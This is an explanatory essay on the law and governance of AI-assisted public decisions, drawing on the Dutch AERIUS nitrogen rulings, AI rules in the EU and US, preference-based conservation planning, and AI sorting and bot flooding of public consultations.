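An environmental group challenged permits for farms near peatland reserves in the south of the country. In its first ruling, on 17 May, the highest administrative court, the Council of State or Raad van State (2017), warned that a partly automated decision could be a "black box" to the people it affected. They could not check how the authority had reached it, which put them at a disadvantage in court. Ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme completely, in time and on their own initiative, in an accessible form. Opponents had to be able to have this material assessed and dispute it with reasons, and a judge had to be able to review the result.

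AERIUS was already unusually open. Anyone could run it on a public website and read 190 factsheets about it, but certain inputs were not justified. The programme expected average deposition to fall from 1,830 moles per hectare in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020. Its own measures accounted for only 50 moles of that fall, about a sixth, and the rest depended on existing trends and policies. But the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though calculated emissions had. The provincial authority told the court that the forecast allowed for this, but no document showed how.

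Hekkelman's *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, an article from a Dutch law firm, lists ten such gaps. For example, the government had not published the calculations behind the 0.05-mole threshold or the basis for its assumptions about how many farms would close. The article also cites a 2015 case about Groningen's ring road in which the court applied similar reasoning. The minister argued that the coordinates in a noise model were too bulky to publish and that experts could make an appointment to see them. The court replied that the government had to attach the data to its report, provide them digitally or, if neither was possible, state where people could inspect them.

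A department that uses an AI adviser would need to go just as far. Publishing the survival model's code would not explain why the plan assumes that 80 per cent of trees survive at the town edge. The department also has to keep old versions of its rules and data. Jurgen Goossens, a law professor quoted in Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, points out that a court looks back at the moment of decision, so it needs the exact rule and data used then. Providing these is harder with a system that keeps learning. Goossens called the AERIUS case a "red flag" because the minister herself could not explain the system.

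The calculations may still have been right. RIVM, the public health institute that manages AERIUS, checked how the software processed emissions and modelled deposition, and found no unexplained differences from its other systems. RIVM was checking its own software, but the court's main complaint in 2017 was also about missing explanations.

### Why openness would not have saved the programme

The 2017 ruling left open whether the programme could lawfully count environmental benefits that had not yet happened. The Council of State thought this might be acceptable, according to slides published by EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges, but it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. After that court replied, the Council ruled on 29 May 2019 that the programme breached the EU's Habitats Directive. The main ground, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer (2019),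 the lower house of parliament, was that the programme allowed potentially harmful activities in anticipation of future improvements, without scientific certainty that nature would not be harmed. Stibbe's *The impact of the Division’s PAN decision* reports that the Council declared several of the programme's legal provisions non-binding.

If ministers had published every assumption in 2015, they would have met the standard set in 2017, but the programme would still have failed in 2019 because it gave farms permission before nature had recovered. A programme that waited for deposition to fall before allowing new projects could still have failed the 2017 test if ministries had withheld its assumptions. The ministries that kept the documents are responsible for the lack of disclosure. More accurate software would not have corrected the policy failure, for which the ministers who designed the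 programme and the parliament that legislated for it are responsible.

The ruling could affect up to 18,000 building projects, DutchNews.nl reported in *Nitrogen emission failings may hit 18,000 building projects* (2019). According to a second letter to the Tweede Kamer, more than 3,300 registered activities needed permission after all, because the thresholds that exempted them had never been lawful. Their owners had followed the official procedure. More than seven years later, many are still waiting for a solution.

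### More precise than the science

Farmers and builders also questioned the calculations, and the government asked the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, a scientific committee led by Leen Hordijk, to review them. Its final report, *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020), found the Dutch system good enough for national estimates but AERIUS Calculator unfit for granting permits.

One reason was false certainty. By then the software was testing projects against a threshold of 0.005 moles (0.07 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year, and its margin of error for a single hectare was many times larger. The committee recommended calculating deposition for groups of hexagons with the same habitat, but accepted that policy needed a low threshold because many small additions could add up to a large one. It left the system's owner to decide whether precaution justified using such uncertain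 results.

The committee also found that AERIUS treated sectors unequally. It ignored deposition more than 5 kilometres from a road but had no such limit for a cowshed. Only about 10 per cent of nitrogen oxides settle within 20 kilometres of their source, so the calculation for a road left out at least nine-tenths of them.

The government kept the Calculator in use, as a letter from its Programma DG Stikstof confirms. It later told the Tweede Kamer that it would apply a 25-kilometre limit to every kind of project. The Council of State accepted this as reasonable, according to DutchNews.nl's *Council of State rejects call for stricter nitrogen limits on construction projects* (2023). The limit is the same for roads and cowsheds, but it still excludes most of the nitrogen oxides.

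The inputs were also flawed. Two studies suggested that "low-emission" cowsheds probably emit more than the official figures show. The Council of State decided that dairy farms with such sheds could get a permit only if they showed by a suitable method that they did no harm (judgment quoted in DutchNews.nl, 2022). Farmers had relied on the official figures when they bought these sheds, and now had to provide the missing evidence themselves.

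In March 2025 the government proposed ignoring any contribution below 1 mole, which is 200 times the existing floor. Rijksoverheid's *Rekenkundige ondergrens voor juridische toets naar Raad van State* (2025) argues that nobody can measure smaller amounts or link them to a source with enough certainty. Arthur Petersen, the professor who developed the scientific case, still regards AERIUS Monitor as the best available science for national totals. He explains that scientists can calibrate those totals against measurements, but not the results for a single project.

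The government now plans to introduce the floor on 1 July 2027. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) describes a bill, sent to parliament in November, that would also replace the current legal targets, which depend on critical deposition values, with limits on emissions from farming, industry and transport by 2035. Each sector can control its emissions more directly than it can control deposition.

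Legal experts fear that the courts will reject the floor as they rejected the earlier exemption, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij*. The minister believes that his conditions, which include preventing too many small projects in succession, cover the legal risks. The condition on small projects is essential because contributions that can't be traced individually can still be harmful in total. A hundred projects that each added 0.9 moles to the same hectare would add 90 moles, more than the old programme's measures were supposed to remove by 2020.

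### The duties behind the rulings

Most democracies require public bodies to give reasons for important decisions, and a precise number is not a reason. In March 2026 the Dutch Council of State annulled a limit of 478,000 flights a year at Schiphol airport. The law limits total noise, and some aircraft are louder than others. The ministry had not adequately explained why fewer flights would mean less noise, according to Up in the Sky's *Plannen Schiphol terug naar tekentafel* (2026). A planting target in hectares has the same weakness if the law requires the government to remove carbon.

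The reasons for a decision also have to address the alternatives. The Raad van State (2019) told the economy minister to explain better why gas extraction in Groningen could not end sooner, because he had not shown what could be done to cut demand faster, or at what cost. An AI adviser that recommends one plan without describing the options it rejected leaves a minister with the same gap in the explanation.

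Officials must also exercise their own judgement. In the British Oxygen case, reported in 1971, a ministry refused investment grants for gas cylinders because its policy was not to fund items that cost less than £25 each. Britain's highest court allowed the policy, as long as the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A department may likewise adopt a rule of normally following the adviser's scores, but if a landowner produces a soil survey that contradicts a score, an official has to consider it. Loyens & Loeff's *Exploring solutions for the Dutch nitrogen impasse* (2025) notes that AERIUS does not always register the benefit of planting a green buffer around a sensitive forest, and recommends making a sound ecological case in such situations.

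A related rule stops officials from handing their powers to someone else without legal authority. In *Lavender* (1970), an English planning minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let a colleague make a decision that the law gave to him. A minister who approves whatever the optimiser returns risks having those approvals quashed too, even after signing each one. The law can allow such reliance on a model by prescribing its use, as it does with AERIUS.

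For the invented region, an adequate statement of reasons might read:

> I have adopted a target of 7,430 hectares. A smaller plan would have kept to the £4 million limit, but it had only a one in three chance of removing 40,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year. I have raised the limit to £4.10 million, which gives an even chance. Foresters objected to 60 hectares beside the river, and we have replaced that land. The data, settings and software version are on the department's website.

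### Warnings about American rules

Former US officials warned in August 2026 that courts might overturn federal rules prepared with AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes two current uses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each public comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to make rules through reasoned decision-making. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

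Being unable to inspect an AI's reasoning may matter less than it seems, because a court reviews the agency's explanation, and nobody can directly inspect an economist's thinking either. In *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that a rule is unlawful if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence. An agency that used AI can pass this test if its reasons and evidence support the rule without relying on the AI.

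A more practical risk is that a tool for sorting comments will miss an important one. The EPA is preparing a tool to pick out the "substantive material" in comments. If 40 of 20,000 comments raise a serious point and the tool finds 95 per cent of them, it misses two. If one of those two shows that a soil map is wrong, the agency may issue the rule without considering the problem. Sorting by sentiment does not help, since a comment can support a rule and still identify a fatal flaw in it.

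National Law Review also expects lawsuits over whether AI-assisted decisions are properly reasoned. It describes a legal symposium that includes an article on whether agencies must disclose details of the algorithms they rely on to make rules. The Dutch court answered a very similar question in 2017.

### Whether policy advice counts as high-risk

Laws written for AI add further duties, but only for certain uses. The EU's AI Act lists its high-risk uses in an annex covering areas such as education, employment, policing and access to essential public benefits. Environmental policy is not on the list, so an AI adviser that sets a regional planting target is very unlikely to be high-risk. One that sets payments is also very unlikely to be, because a planting grant is hardly essential public assistance like sickness or housing benefit. Either system could become high-risk if it also controlled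 a safety component of the water supply.

The Act requires public bodies to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. But the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A department that checks its briefing properly may therefore not have to mention the AI under this rule.

In the United States, the "principal basis" test that the EPA applied to its comment-summarising pilot comes from the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21. A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. A regional planting target would probably not qualify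 because it does not decide anybody's rights, but a system that rejects individual applications for payment comes closer.

The agency decides what counts as a principal basis. This gives it an incentive to understate its reliance on its adviser, since admitting heavy reliance brings more duties than describing the same output as background. Labels can also reveal little. The Dutch register, for example, lists AERIUS under "other algorithms" rather than "impactful algorithms", and the field for an impact assessment is empty.

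Both sets of rules focus on harm to people's rights and safety. Emissions from badly sited trees affect each person only slightly, so they can be serious in total without triggering either classification. The general duties to give reasons and exercise judgement apply regardless of classification, so they are the better protection for most environmental advice.

### Who answers for trees on peat

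Suppose that 300 of the 5,430 valley hectares in the invented region's plan turn out to be peat, which an old soil map recorded as ordinary soil. The plan expected this land to remove 1,680 tonnes of CO₂ a year. It emits 300 tonnes instead, and the department is paying £180,000 a year for it. Each party had a different chance to prevent this:

| Party | Duty | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | State the map's date, scale and known errors, and warn users about corrections | The department, under its contract |
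| Developer | Enforce the ban on peat, flag parcels with old or conflicting soil data, and log which map the software used | The department, under its contract |
| Department | Put the ban in the commission, survey the soil before offering a contract, and record the result | The minister, the courts and the auditor |
| Minister | Ask how officials checked for peat, publish reasons, and correct the policy if it fails | Parliament |
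| Auditor | Visit a sample of sites and report whether the others did their jobs | Parliament |

Who is at fault depends on what each party knew and did. If the supplier knew about the peat and told nobody, it is mainly to blame, and the department may be able to recover money from it, as the Australian government did from Deloitte. If the supplier sent a correction that the developer never loaded, the developer is at fault. If the software flagged the parcels but officials skipped the soil survey to meet a deadline, the department is to blame. A minister who knew this and approved the scheme anyway shares the blame.

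In every version, the department has to explain the error to the public and put it right, because it chose the supplier and the developer, and the farmers had no contract with either. Farmers who planted in good faith should not have to repay the money. Otherwise, the scheme would treat them like the Dutch farms that relied on an unlawful exemption.

Contracts need to assign these duties in advance. The Hordijk committee recommended clearly separating the client, who coordinates the work, from the contractor, and protecting scientific independence. If one ministry sets the target, builds the adviser and checks its output, an auditor will struggle to find out who overlooked a warning.

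### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers think certain machines make it impossible to assign responsibility in this way. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. A machine that learns as it operates may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else could be held responsible instead. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

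The argument is strongest for machines that act without waiting for approval. An AI adviser changes nothing until an official adopts its recommendation. Officials may be unable to predict the adviser's output, but they can read it, ask for evidence and refuse it. They also know in advance that it may be wrong. Ministers have always relied on experts whose reasoning they could not fully follow, and people still hold someone responsible for the experts' advice.

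This reply works only if the official could really have refused. If the law requires a permit officer to use AERIUS, whoever wrote that law is responsible for the method. The official also needs enough time to review the plan. An official given four hours to approve the valley plan's 775 or so plots has less than 19 seconds for each, so the signature is stronger evidence of fault by the manager who set the deadline than by the official.

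Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to take control in confusing conditions. Much of the later criticism fell on the pilots.

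In the Dutch case, blame spread to people with little control over the policy. After the 2019 ruling, farmers protested at RIVM, although the institute had not made the decision to grant permits on the basis of future improvements. With advisory AI, too, there will usually be somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person, so Elish's worry is a better guide to its risks than Matthias's gap.

Reasonable checks will miss some errors. A soil survey can miss a pocket of peat between two sampling points. Nobody deserves blame for that, but the department still has to explain what happened, stop the payments and restore the land. The same would be true if a human surveyor had drawn up the plan.

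### Whether officials defer to machines

An official who is free to reject an algorithm's advice may still follow it out of habit. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that could cast doubt on it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

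| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 904 | No evidence | Yes, for both kinds of advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

In their experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they measured as greater deference to an algorithm than to a human expert. That is reassuring, but officials might still be poor at rejecting bad advice if they trust a mistaken algorithm and a mistaken expert equally. Making a single decision in a survey also differs from approving hundreds of plots to a deadline, using a system that has usually been right.

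The second experiment found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. If they are right, the scandal's effect may fade.

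In a planting scheme, an official who thinks smallholders are unreliable may accept every low score for a small farm but question low scores for large ones. Each decision would look like independent judgement. The department could detect the pattern by recording when officials overrule the adviser and comparing the rates for small and large farms.

### AI systems in official posts

Two governments have gone further and given AI systems official titles. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions and give technical advice, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Ministers still take the cabinet's decisions, and the president signs federal laws.

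Albania's Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the minister for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. But the presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for creating and running Diella. In Bovens's terms, he is the actor, and parliament can question him about a bad contract.

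The Emirati system advises people who decide, while Rama's plan would transfer decisions to the software, so it would need a clear legal basis. Neither title exposes the system to any penalty, and a person still signs the decisions in both countries.

Giving an adviser a seat in cabinet may even make its advice harder to examine. Many governments keep cabinet discussions secret for decades so that ministers can speak freely. If a planting adviser gave its recommendation there, the plan and the rejected options could become secret too. A department can avoid this by publishing the adviser's technical record separately and keeping only the ministers' discussion confidential.

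## Public participation and democratic control

A minister can give sound reasons for a planting plan and still have to answer to people who had no say in it. In the invented region, the optimiser chose 5,430 hectares of valley using data on soil, cost and tree survival. It had no data on which field a village uses for its summer fair, or on whether residents want woods. Before AI advisers existed, conservation scientists were already arguing about how far large-scale plans can take such things into account.

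### The dispute over priority maps

A global priority map ranks places around the world by how much they matter for conservation. Wyborn and Evans (2021), in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, found more than 150 journal articles since 2000 that mapped or ranked conservation areas on a global scale. They argue that the growing number of maps is becoming counterproductive. Mapmakers have to convert data from many countries to a standard format, and they lose whatever doesn't fit. A community's reasons for protecting a grove, for example, are hard to express as a layer of numbers. The finished map looks objective, although its makers, often at Western institutions, chose what to include.

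Wyborn and Evans also doubt that the maps are much use, because people make most conservation decisions at national level or below, and few national climate or biodiversity strategies contain such maps. But they accept that global maps can provide a rough first analysis and can reveal deforestation where national data are unreliable.

Governments have promised to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. *Avoiding an impending collision in international conservation* warns that this effort could reproduce old inequalities if planners leave out the rights and needs of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

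Chaplin Kramer, Brauman and colleagues (2022), in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales*, agree that conservation has to be rooted locally, but call the choice between local and global a "false dichotomy". A species' risk of extinction depends on how rare it is worldwide, which nobody can judge from one place. Species and ecosystems also cross national borders. Companies and development banks already make decisions on a global scale, and will keep doing so with or without maps of nature. Chaplin Kramer and colleagues add that a scientific body advising the UN biodiversity convention cited several global maps when governments were preparing their current targets.

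Both sides can be right about usefulness, because maps can influence international targets and still be missing from the national plans for meeting them. Their other claims concern different mistakes, some made in local planning and others in global mapping. Suppose the only four woods where a rare beetle lives are all in one parish. Residents see it in every wood they visit, so a parish plan may give it no priority. If three neighbouring parishes each protect their favourite wood, the gaps between the woods may also be too wide for other species to cross. A global map could reveal both problems, but it might also record the parish common as empty grassland when forty families graze sheep there.

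In the forest maps that Fesenmyer and colleagues compared, changing an input map mattered far more in some places than it did globally. This supports Wyborn and Evans on local errors and is a reason to check large maps locally, but it does not show that local schemes would protect the beetle without a large map.

*The mismeasure of conservation* argues that planners can predict the impact of conservation in space and time, and should use those predictions to set targets. Researchers could use such predictions to test the two approaches, comparing how many species and livelihoods would survive under a central plan, a set of local plans and a combination of the two. Until they do, it is reasonable to use large-scale analysis to identify scarce habitats and to involve local people in choosing the fields.

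### Training an adviser on people's preferences

*Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining top-down and bottom-up priorities in one system. The team's planner, CAPTAIN, normally learns from a score for species and costs. The new design, revised in August 2026, adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that AI companies use to make language models' answers match people's preferences.

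The reward then has an ecological part and a human part:

total reward = ecological reward + α × human reward

The weight α on local preferences can be zero or any positive number. If plan P scores 10 for ecology and 2 for local preferences, and plan Q scores 7 and 5, then P wins when α is below 1 and Q wins when it is above 1. Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying α to show how much ecological benefit would be lost for each gain in local support.

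The human part can come from several kinds of feedback. One is a pairwise choice, in which people see two plans and pick one. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns many such choices into scores:

chance of preferring plan 1 = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two plans, and e is about 2.718. If people are evenly split, the scores are equal. If 73 per cent prefer plan 1, its score is about one point higher.

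People can also mark places on a map, such as a hunting ground or a sacred site. The software spreads each mark over the surrounding land, raising or lowering the reward for choosing that land. A radius that is too narrow may protect a shrine but not the path to it. The software can also convert written or spoken comments into numbers that represent patterns of preference.

CAPTAIN first draws up a plan from the ecological and cost data. Local people respond to it through workshops, surveys or citizens' juries, and CAPTAIN runs again with their feedback. This repeats until the plan is satisfactory.

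This answers only part of Wyborn and Evans's criticism. Residents can correct the map, but they are reacting to somebody else's plan, and the software still has to turn everything they tell it into numbers. Silvestro and colleagues also present only a design, with no field results. Three of the five researchers are affiliated with Captain Technologies, a company that shares the software's name.

### Averages and the worst-served group

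Local people often disagree with each other, so the system needs a rule for combining their preferences. Suppose that three groups in the invented region score two plans out of 10:

| Plan | Townspeople | Landowners | Graziers | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

A rule that maximises the average picks A. Silvestro and colleagues prefer a rule that maximises the welfare of the worst-served group, which picks B. With R₁, R₂ and R₃ as the three groups' scores, the rule is:

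choose the plan with the highest value of min(R₁, R₂, R₃)

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows why a single score for everybody can fail a minority. When software fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, it effectively averages the groups' preferences, weighted by their share of the data. Suppose that 80 per cent of respondents are townspeople and landowners, nine in ten of whom prefer option A, and the other 20 per cent are graziers, nine in ten of whom prefer option B. Overall, 74 per cent prefer A, so the software scores A clearly higher.

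Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the mismatch has a minimum size, which grows as a group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In their test with film reviews, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored length. Their tests covered language models, so they don't show how well the rule would work for land.

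The worst-served rule has problems too. It would reject plan B in favour of a plan that every group scores at 5.1, even though two groups would lose 0.9 points each and the third would gain only 0.1. It also assumes that a 5 from a landowner means the same as a 5 from a grazier.

Groups can also gain by exaggerating. The townspeople and landowners might each score another plan, D, at 2, while the graziers score it at 8. If everyone is honest, B still wins. But if the graziers claim that B is worth 0 to them, the lowest scores become 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for D, so D wins.

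The rule may not protect small groups as intended. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that a language model trained with the worst-served method gave a minority worse responses as the minority's share of the data fell. A department that hears from three graziers and thousands of townspeople therefore needs to seek out more graziers before it runs the software.

Silvestro and colleagues accept that no single plan can satisfy groups that disagree deeply. They suggest that the software could return several acceptable plans for people to discuss. This is better than having it choose a single plan, because the groups can question each other's scores.

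### Who sets the weights

An average can also protect minorities if it gives their scores more weight. Silvestro and colleagues suggest that vulnerable or displaced groups could receive higher weights, partly to prevent "elite capture", in which the loudest or best-connected people dominate. But they think a weighted average can still produce a compromise that satisfies nobody.

In the example, if the graziers have a weight of w and the other groups have a weight of 1, plan A scores 18 + w and plan B scores 12 + 5w. Plan B scores higher when w is above 1.5, so an engineer who raises the graziers' weight from 1.4 to 1.6 switches the result from plan A to plan B.

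How the groups are defined matters just as much. If the landowners' score of 6 for plan B combines a 9 from owners with a 3 from their tenants, the lowest score is really 3. The rule can protect the tenants only if somebody lists them as a separate group.

An elected council or a minister should make these decisions. The written commission should include them, along with the groups and the value of α, and the department should publish what the adviser would recommend under other weights. If each group had one vote, A would win by two to one, so choosing B means overriding a majority to protect a minority. Democracies often do this openly, through rights and constitutions.

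The department can also protect the ecological goal by requiring every plan to meet the 40,000-tonne target. Otherwise, a plan that plants almost nothing might upset nobody and so win under the worst-served rule.

People's scores also depend on what the government offers them. Silvestro and colleagues point out that conservation often benefits a whole country while its burdens fall on a few places. Communities may want something in return, such as a share of tourism revenue or stronger property rights. Graziers who give plan A a score of 1 might give it 6 if it paid them for their lost grazing. The department should therefore include the payment in each plan before asking for scores.

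### Why simulated citizens cannot replace real ones

Before involving a community, Silvestro and colleagues would test the system with language models playing roles such as local officials and community representatives. The tests would show which kind of feedback the system handles best, how much feedback it takes to change a plan, and what happens when feedback is contradictory. Finding faults this way would avoid wasting residents' time.

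Silvestro and colleagues insist that such tests must never replace consultation. The text used to train commercial models badly under-represents Indigenous knowledge, and a simulated resident has no lived experience and no authority to speak for anyone.

A more accurate model would not solve the problem, because predicting people's agreement is different from obtaining it. Even if software correctly predicts that a valley farmer would accept plan B, she has had no chance to bargain, hear her neighbours' objections or change her mind. Unlike a simulated farmer, she can also vote against the council that approved the plan.

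### When the public can intervene

People can challenge an AI-assisted plan at several stages, and what they can change depends on the stage:

| Stage | What people can challenge | Example from the invented region |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The aims, weights and constraints | Residents ask for a limit on how much of any parish can become woodland |
| Draft plan | The data, assumptions and sites | Residents report that a proposed site is the field for their summer fair |
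| Final decision | The minister's reasons and choice | Members of parliament press the minister to choose a smaller plan |
| Court | Whether the decision was lawful | A village claims that the department withheld the survival data |

The objective has the most influence on the plan, but few people take an interest until a map shows trees planned for their land. By then they can usually correct the plan's facts but not change its aims. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) imagines a county where residents read an AI-drafted housing plan and point out that it leaves out the many domestic workers who live there. The software then finds that the county's economic plans and school budgets leave them out too. At this stage, the same residents would find it harder to argue for a different purpose.

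The Aarhus Convention is the main treaty on the public's rights to information, participation and justice in environmental matters. It was signed in Denmark in 1998 and has been in force since 2001. Its parties include the EU, the UK and most other European countries, but not the United States.

Under the Aarhus Convention, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to provide it. The convention's definition of environmental information includes the economic analyses and assumptions used in environmental decisions, so it should cover the carbon price and the costs in a planting model. An authority can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality, but it has to interpret these grounds narrowly and consider the public interest. A supplier might still persuade it to withhold source code. The Dutch court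 in the AERIUS case went further by requiring the government to publish its data and assumptions without waiting for a request.

The public has a right to participate early, while all options are still open, and the authority must take due account of the result. A department that runs the AI adviser, settles on one plan and then invites comments is unlikely to meet this standard. It could comply by consulting the public first on what to ask the adviser, and later on several contrasting plans.

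The treaty is stricter about individual projects, such as power stations, than about plans. For a project, the authority must publish its decision with reasons. The treaty does not require this for plans and programmes, which would include a regional planting target, so people have to rely on national law for any such duty. For general policies, governments need only try, as far as appropriate, to give the public opportunities to participate.

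People whose requests for information fail can go to a court or another independent body. Members of the public can also challenge breaches of national environmental law, if they meet any legal criteria for bringing a case. The procedure has to be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive. But a court normally decides whether the government acted lawfully, not whether another plan would have been better, so residents who want fewer trees need to win that argument earlier.

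### Sorting 50,000 responses

Governments have started to use AI to read the comments they invite from the public. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the UK government set up to review the water industry in England and Wales, used a government tool called Consult to sort responses into themes. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government hopes that wider use will save officials 75,000 days of work a year.

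The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. It considered two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. The government's figure may therefore overstate how many responses Consult sorted.

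The government reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when themes are missed or wrongly assigned. Consult still sorted well by this measure, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

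The 22 hours of checks would allow less than two seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample. Outsiders would need the original responses to repeat the work. Ministers have told Parliament that publishing them is up to the Commission (Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*).

Guidance from the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, now offers a better model. According to *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), a council or developer that uses AI to summarise public responses must also provide the originals. The guidance is not binding, but a department could adopt the same rule for comments on a planting plan.

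Counting themes also cannot show which comments are right. Haycock notes that one good point can affect a planning decision, while a hundred poor arguments carry little weight. An official therefore has to search for new evidence separately, even if the software sorts opinions well.

### Mass-produced submissions

Software can both sort public comments and write them. In 2023 the UK government consulted on restrictions on smoking and vaping and received 118,756 responses. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 90,835 of them came from bots. Officials identified them because many were duplicates, arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses, and contained data that nobody could have submitted by filling in the form by hand.

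All but two of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. After officials removed the bot responses, 79.6 per cent of the rest supported restrictions. If officials had kept them, support would have appeared to be about 19 per cent, assuming everyone answered that question. Those bots were crude, but a campaign that worded every response differently and sent each one from a different address would be much harder to detect.

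A case in California is less clear. In June 2025, the Los Angeles area's air quality agency was considering rules to phase out gas appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated through CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning platform, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules seven to five (Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*).

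When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026). This shows that some comments were false, but not how many or whether they changed the vote.

Many people also use AI to express their own complaints. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that complaints to British councils used to be about two pages long and are now mostly around ten times that length, often citing irrelevant or invented law. The UK's information regulator says that a request for information still counts if AI drafted it. This is sensible, because a tenant farmer who could never afford a lawyer can now write a competent objection. A department that rejected every AI-written comment would shut such people out again.

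*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the researcher Chris Schmitz, who suggests limiting each citizen to one contribution. That would require identity checks, which may put off genuine respondents.

A flood of fake responses would be especially dangerous for a system like the one Silvestro and colleagues propose if it took feedback from an open website. Thousands of false choices between plans could change the system's reward, and therefore its plan, without any official reading them. A rule that gives priority to the worst-served group would not prevent this, because an invented group that claimed to hate every plan but one could decide the result.

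A safer approach is to use open comments and random samples for different purposes. Officials can read open comments for facts and arguments, where the number of copies doesn't matter. To find out what people want, they can survey a random sample of residents, or select 40 by lottery for a citizens' jury that hears evidence and discusses the plans. Sending 20,000 emails would not affect who is chosen. The department would still need to meet small groups such as the graziers separately, since a jury of 40 might include none of them.

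### What the rules for human advisers offer

Governments already have rules for taking expert advice without giving up control. The UK's Climate Change Committee, set up under the Climate Change Act 2008, advises on carbon budgets, which cap the country's emissions over five years. The government must consider this advice before setting a budget, and must publish its reasons if it chooses a different level. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must respond to each report by 15 October.

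In February 2025, the CCC published its advice for 2038 to 2042, which recommended cutting emissions to 87 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040 (Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025)). A committee of MPs then examined the advice at the government's invitation. It warned that the public might withdraw consent if costs fell unevenly, and asked for an assessment of which groups would lose most, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

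In June 2026 the government proposed a cut of about 87 per cent and gave its reasons (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*). Ministers followed the experts, but critics had more than 15 months beforehand to examine the figure.

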